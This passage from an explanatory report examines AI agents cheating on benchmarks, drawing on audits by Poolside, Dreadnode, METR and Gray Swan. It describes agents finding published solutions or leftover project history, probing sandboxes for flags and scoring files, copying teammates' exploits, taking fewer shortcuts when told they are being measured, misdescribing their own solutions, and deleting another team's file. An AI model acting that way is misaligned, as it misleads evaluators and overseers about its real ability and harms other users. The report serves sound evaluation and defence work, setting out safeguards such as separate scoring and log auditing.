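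Poolside removed the later history and then read a sample of logs from the repaired tasks. The sample contained further exploits, which the team would have missed if it had stopped after the first repair. Most involved agents searching the internet for published solutions. Blocking a major code-hosting site helped on some benchmarks, but task setup and scoring also needed that site, and honest agents use it to study the libraries they work with.

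Adams and colleagues give no score for the repaired benchmark, so nobody outside Poolside can tell how much of the jump came from the leftover history. To measure this, a team can run the models from before and after the jump on both versions of the tasks. Suppose the two models score 44% and 64% on the original version, and 43% and 46% on the repaired one. The gain falls from 20 points to 3, so about 17 points came from the leftover history.

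Some cases remained hard to classify. In one graphics task, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it for inspiration without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues regard this as a normal engineering skill. Reviewers can see from a log what the agent read, but the team has to decide which sources are allowed, preferably before the run. Poolside tried a rule against using online solutions or the project's history. In early tests this reduced the cheating without ending it, and the cheating that remained could no longer be blamed on an unclear task.

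Poolside is now recording the agents' network requests and adding more detail to its sandbox logs. Adams and colleagues report that simple improvements to the tools for reading logs helped people find many more failures.

### Dreadnode: 1,518 logs from 22 models

In *Every Model Cheats*, published by the security company Dreadnode in July 2026, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues measured how much such behaviour can change benchmark results. They audited 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent must find a hidden string, called a flag, by defeating a deliberately weak program or cipher. The agents had web access.

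Each model attempted every task once under each of three instructions, which produced 1,518 logs (the paper calls them traces). One model stopped almost immediately in most of its attempts under one instruction, so the analysis leaves out those 23 logs and uses the other 1,495. The audit had four stages:

1. A language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each log and decided whether the agent had cheated.
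2. A simple program searched each log for telltale patterns, such as a web search that named the competition a task came from.
3. The judge looked again at everything that the program had flagged and the judge had not.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked the flagged actions.

The second stage was necessary because the judge tended to miss evidence in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log had about 111.

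When models were given no instruction about cheating, they cheated in 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%). Kouremetis and colleagues removed those passes, which lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. They call the lower figure the solve rate. GPT-5.4 dropped from ten passes to two, but GPT-5.5 only from 19 to 15. All but one of the 22 models cheated at least once.

| Instruction | Attempts with cheating | Passes with cheating | Pass rate | Solve rate |
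|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve the task legitimately | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| List of forbidden actions, with automatic failure | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The solve rate that Kouremetis and colleagues treat as a measure of genuine ability can be far too low. Without an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 passes, only eight of them clean. With the instruction, it had 20, all clean, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks on which it had cheated. Removing tainted passes is right for reporting what the evidence supports, but a fair estimate of ability requires a new attempt without the shortcut.

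The 37.1% also depends on what counts as cheating. Without an instruction, the agents were free to search the web, so many of them broke no stated rule. The audit also classified searches by intent, so an agent that looked for a published solution, found nothing useful and then solved the task itself still counted as having cheated. A record of what each agent downloaded would help separate these cases.

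Other errors could make the figure too low. If both the judge and the pattern search flagged nothing in a log, the audit normally counted it as clean, so the figure leaves out exploits that both missed. The judge was also one of the 22 models under test, and Kouremetis and colleagues did not measure its accuracy on these logs beforehand.

The instructions changed where the agents looked for answers. With no instruction, 161 of the 167 attempts with cheating involved the web. Under the strictest instruction, 25 of 43 did, and 20 involved searching the sandbox for flags or scoring files, with some attempts involving both. A monitor that watched only web use would have caught 96% of the cheating with no instruction and 58% under the strictest one.

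Comparisons between individual models need more caution because each model attempted each task only once per instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks out of 23. Kouremetis's shorter *Every Model Cheats* (2026), on Dreadnode's website, reports that an instruction increased cheating in four models, but according to the full paper, such increases are indistinguishable from noise.

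### Why earlier audits found much less

Two earlier audits of Cybench had made cheating look rare. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST found it in about 0.3% of logs in 2025, and a study called Meerkat found it in 16 of 464 successful logs (3.4%) in April 2026.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of denominator. In Dreadnode's runs without an instruction, passes with cheating were 37.1% of all passes but only 15.4% of all attempts. The choice of denominator therefore changes the rate by a factor of about two, which is far too small to explain the difference between 0.3% and 37.1%.

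The difference in how Meerkat and Dreadnode define cheating matters more. Meerkat counted runs in which the agent solved the task by finding a public solution or overwriting the tests. Dreadnode also counted searches that found nothing and attempts to find the answer inside the sandbox. It included runs that failed the task, which is why its count of runs with cheating (167) is more than twice its count of passing runs with cheating (78).

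Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that the earlier evaluations may have included instructions against cheating by default. Their results support this explanation, since 5.9% of passes under the strictest instruction involved cheating, fairly close to Meerkat's 3.4%. The audits also covered different models, and NIST notes that newer models may have had chances to learn such exploits during training. No published comparison separates these causes. Running Dreadnode's four stages on the older logs would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

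### Keeping answers and scoring files out of reach

Logs are easier to interpret if the agent has few opportunities to interfere with the score. One safeguard is for the harness to copy only the submitted program or answer into a fresh sandbox when the agent finishes, and to score it there with code the agent could never reach. This also makes it easier to restrict the agent's network access, because the scoring step can keep its own.

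Separate scoring protects the calculation of the score, but an agent can still cheat to get the answer. Dreadnode's harness checked every flag outside the agent's sandbox after the run had ended, and more than a third of the passes still involved cheating.

If scoring has to happen in the agent's sandbox, the harness should restore the scoring files from a clean copy before each run. Otherwise, one candidate's change to a shared test file could alter the scores of all later candidates in a search loop. Before restoring the files, the harness should compare their fingerprints with those of the clean copy, because restoring a file destroys the evidence that a candidate changed it.

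Held-out tests and reference solutions should also stay out of the image, the saved file system that each sandbox starts from. Poolside's leftover history was a failure of this kind. Before the first run, an auditor can search the image, including any version history, for distinctive lines from the reference solution.

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that follows this principle. The search rewrites a coding agent's prompts, tools and control logic so that the agent writes code that works and resists attacks. The agent sees the task but not the attacks that will test its code. Two further sets of tasks stay hidden from both the model that proposes changes and the rule that selects the winner. The search cannot change a small interface that the evaluator needs, but it may change almost everything else.

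On one benchmark, an earlier search method raised security by 20 percentage points on the tasks used in the search but not at all on hidden tasks of an unfamiliar kind. Yu and colleagues' method gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the hidden ones. Each set had only 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points, but the earlier method's drop from 20 points to zero is equivalent to six tasks.

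Prevention matters more as the number of runs grows. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks, or about 41 per second. At ten minutes per log, reading them all would take one person more than 8,000 working years. The report also describes infrastructure with controlled network access and tasks that use several containers, which are isolated environments on shared machines. A team can use this setup to keep the scoring code in a container that the agent cannot enter.

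Agents that can see an exploit can copy it even after a team has caught it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

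Many search loops show earlier programs to the model that writes the next one, so an exploit in one program may spread to later ones. Giving the exploit a score of zero is not enough if its code still appears in later prompts. The team should delete it from the pool, then use the record of prompts to find and recheck every candidate written from a prompt that contained it.

### Using the score to choose which logs to read

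METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simple way to choose which runs to read first. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, METR's staff read by hand the runs in which OpenAI's o3 had scored implausibly high. They found exploits in three groups of tasks, then read every run in those groups. This revealed far more exploits, because many attempts had failed and so had not produced high scores.

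The method does not work where scores have a low ceiling. Many tasks in HCAST, another of METR's test sets, are pass-or-fail, so an exploit and an honest solution both score 1. For HCAST, METR had another model read the outputs and report suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so a person still had to check the results.

Poolside's case suggests monitoring the pass rate as a partial solution for pass-or-fail tasks. A sudden rise in the pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro can be implausible even though no single pass is.

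An auditor should decide which scores count as implausible before seeing the results. The threshold can come from a physical limit, a proven bound, the best human result or the search's own recent progress. Exploits with modest gains will stay below any such threshold, so the auditor should also read some logs at random. If 50 random logs contain no exploit, the share of all logs that contain one is probably below 6%, at 95% confidence.

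### How often current models cheat

The newest public figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Cawley's TechRadar article of 6 December appears to be based on it. The tracker's test has 25 scenarios, and the rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal.

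| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The differences between the best and worst models are large, but the differences among the top models are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

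These rates cover more than exploitation of an evaluator, because Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary to reach their goal. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

How often a model takes shortcuts also depends heavily on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking shortcuts. It took one in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one environment. If they hold more widely, a model that recognises a test could take shortcuts less often there than in ordinary work. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some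 of its own solutions, giving numbers that differed from the code, so the log and the code are more reliable than the agent's summary.

A low rate of cheating limits the error in an ordinary benchmark. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, cheating can raise its pass rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. A low rate protects an automated search much less, because the search selects the highest score. At the same rate, 1,000 independent candidates would almost always include an exploit. Keeping the chance of any exploit below 1% would require a rate of about one in 100,000, and the search could still select an ordinary mistake that happened to score well.

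A lower rate of cheating changes how an auditor should choose logs. At Dreadnode's rate of 33%, eight random logs give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At 0.8%, the auditor would need 373 logs for the same chance, and a larger share of an automated detector's alarms would be false. It makes more sense to start with the winner's complete log, then read logs with implausible scores, changed scoring files or unexpected network requests.
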